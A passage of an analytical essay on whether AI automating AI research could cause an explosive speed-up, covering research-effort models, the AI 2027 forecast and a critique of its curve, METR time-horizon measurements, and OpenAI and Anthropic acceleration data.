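Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that it is proportional to the square root of each. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 1.41, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The condition for an explosion therefore changes from r > 1 to r/2 > 1. An r of 1.4, measured while researchers and their computers were both increasing, would then count as 0.7, and there would be no explosion.

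Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers can run more of them. If r starts at 1.4, each doubling of software efficiency must allow at least 0.43 doublings in the number of experiments to keep r from falling below 1 under these assumptions. This seems plausible if researchers can learn what they need from small models.

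Rapid progress is less plausible if researchers can't test their ideas on small models. Some improvements work, or can be seen to work, only in very large models. If researchers have to test such ideas at the largest scale their computers allow, better software improves the model each run produces but doesn't let them do more runs. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Updates from METR report* that progress might be much slower if it depends on algorithms that have to be tested this way.

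Square roots are also a generous assumption, because they let unlimited labour make up for any shortage of experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, research effort hits a ceiling, as output does in economists' models of weak links. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting shares, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. An investigation at Anthropic in November 2026 cast some doubt on this prediction.

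### AI 2027 and the 45-month infinity

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the most widely read forecast of AI automating AI research, in April 2025. The forecast also involves an infinity, but not one that comes from r. The main text is a story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast relied on a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

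One part of the simulation used time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. *AI 2027* used the stricter 80 percent horizon. It estimated that this horizon was 15 minutes at the start of the simulation and would double in 4.5 months.

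They assigned roughly 40 percent probability to a curve on which every doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and about the same to one on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The doubling times on the second curve have a finite sum, like those in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. With q = 0.9, they total 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite.

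| Doublings | Time horizon, in working time | Months elapsed, shrinking doublings | Months elapsed, constant doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 8.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 6 weeks | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16.3 | 10 years | 36.9 | 73 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43.1 | 135 |

The two lead forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. That difference changes the forecast date by more than two years on the constant schedule, but by less than eight months on the shrinking one. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

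In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) worked out the equation behind the curve, which the forecasters had described only in words. The curve is a hyperbola like the one von Foerster fitted to population, but much steeper. It reaches infinity before 2030, so the equation gives a complex number with a negative real part for the time horizon in that year.

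The date of the infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate of shrinkage. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon does not affect it. On the same schedule, an AI that could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach ten-year tasks just eight months later than one that started at 15 minutes. The forecasters also fixed the rate of shrinkage at 10 percent in every simulation, although few other numbers in the model mattered as much.

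titotal, a computational physicist, accepted that a curve with an infinity can be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but wanted some reason to choose this one. The forecasters had offered several:

- Going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might take about half as much new skill as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The arithmetic is right, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9^6 is about a half. titotal doubted the premise, because tutorials can get an amateur through a week's job but hardly through a year's.
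- Doublings had recently sped up, from 7 months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months in 2024–2025. That rests on few data points and fits many curves.
- Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make progress look faster than it was, so it counted against the curve.
- A superhuman AI would presumably have an infinite time horizon, because it could match people on tasks of any length.

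The last argument is that an AI whose success rate never fell below half, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon with only finite ability. This is one of Ord's harmless infinities, like the average time between failures for a machine that never fails. It is a reasonable basis for modeling a time horizon that becomes infinite, but it doesn't support the 45-month date or the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

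It also means that the infinity comes from the shrinking doublings, which describe how task length relates to skill, and not from machines improving machines. The forecasters added the effect of AI on AI research in a separate step, which moved the date even earlier.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and he let the rate of shrinkage vary in an updated model. He still defended the original as the least bad model available, and thought one advantage of publishing it was that people could criticize it. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz appreciated the critique's substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data.

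In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with its AI Futures Model, which treats coding, the judgment to choose good experiments, and the computing power to run them as separate inputs. It forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the simulation had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The newer model is better because a reader can disagree with a specific step in it. It also predicted how soon AI would speed up research, which could be checked within a year.

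### Time horizons in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50 percent time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

The measured rise in the time horizon, from one hour to 27, does not confirm the shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027*. Over the 20 months from March 2025, that schedule, which starts at 4.5 months and shrinks, multiplies the horizon by 48, while a constant doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies it by 47. The measured rise is smaller than both and close to the 22-fold rise from a constant 4.5 months. These comparisons mix the 50 and 80 percent horizons, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the two follow very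 similar trends.

The two curves will soon diverge. On the shrinking schedule, the doubling time should now be 2.5 months, and the horizon should grow 74-fold over the next year, compared with tenfold if the doubling time stays constant at 3.6 months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, though a hyperbola looks like an exponential until quite late.

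The measurements are becoming less reliable just as they start to matter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, which is why it needed a new one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under various ways of handling the uncertainty in human times. The horizons themselves are less robust, since counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent.

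The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise. An AI that improved at a steady rate would appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards. Chalmers had faced the same problem in measuring intelligence, where a change of scale can turn equal steps into shrinking ones.

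METR's new tests also include tasks that can't be graded automatically. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since r > 1 leads to an explosion only when AI does all of the research, the slowest-improving part of research matters more than the average, and choosing what to investigate may be that part.

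### Inside OpenAI

Companies have started to publish figures for their own research, where the tasks are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models.

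A success rate just under half on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that an extrapolation of METR's chart gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

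Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, and METR has never claimed otherwise. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. His evidence on the growth rate is harder to interpret, because the tasks changed along with the agents. OpenAI noted in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people hand over harder tasks as soon as the agents can manage the easy ones, the success rate can stay almost flat while the agents' ability rises quickly. Some of the tasks may also be impossible.

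The earlier post also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under a person's direction. The company expected research as a whole to speed up by less than its figures for coding and experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with researchers. It found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress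 by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour this implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from both better software and more computing. If computing grows at the old rate, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed two-thirds. If research depends on the square root of labour, labour must then have risen to between six and nine times its old level. Because faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, Cotra guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve times.

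This evidence bears on the computing bottleneck. If extra labour could at most double research effort, it would be hard for software to improve 2.5 times as fast. Davidson concludes that the results rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, which some economists hold. A slightly higher ceiling would have had no effect yet, so the results don't rule out weaker versions.

Cotra's figures are weaker evidence for an explosion than they first appear, because they imply that ten times the labour only doubled overall progress. Doubling progress again might take roughly another tenfold increase in labour, and whether that happens depends on how much better at research the next models are. Davidson divides the loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. The loop accelerates only if the three links together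 return more than was put in. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously believed, the second somewhat stronger and the third slightly stronger, but that whether the loop accelerates "still could go either way".

Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also considers that possible and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. But outsiders cannot check the most important step, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR's conclusion still deserves weight because its experts saw the data.

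### Acceleration without feedback

METR had to look inside the company because shorter doubling times alone do not show that AI is improving AI. Anything else that grew faster over the same period could have shortened them.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew faster each year: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. As an illustration, if companies had spent all of this revenue on computing and time horizons had doubled each time revenue doubled, the doubling times would have been 7.2 months, then 5.4, then 4. The measured doubling times are similar. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, or about 6 months and 4.4, and METR now gives 3.6 months. The resemblance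 shows that a curve like the one in *AI 2027* can appear without machines doing any research, though it doesn't show that spending caused the acceleration.

Companies also changed how they spent the money, putting far more computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

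That slowdown has not appeared so far. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year, the same pace the article's title gives for the start of 2026. But the pace has not visibly increased over those months either, though it should have if a strong feedback loop had taken over.

Rising revenue creates a separate feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computers, which train better AI. It resembles the loop Alexander described in 2019, but it depends on chip factories and power stations, so it has a delay that rewriting software does not. Telling the two loops apart requires measuring how much AI improves for a given amount of computing and spending, and whether that figure rises as machines take over more of the research. The companies have the records needed to measure this.
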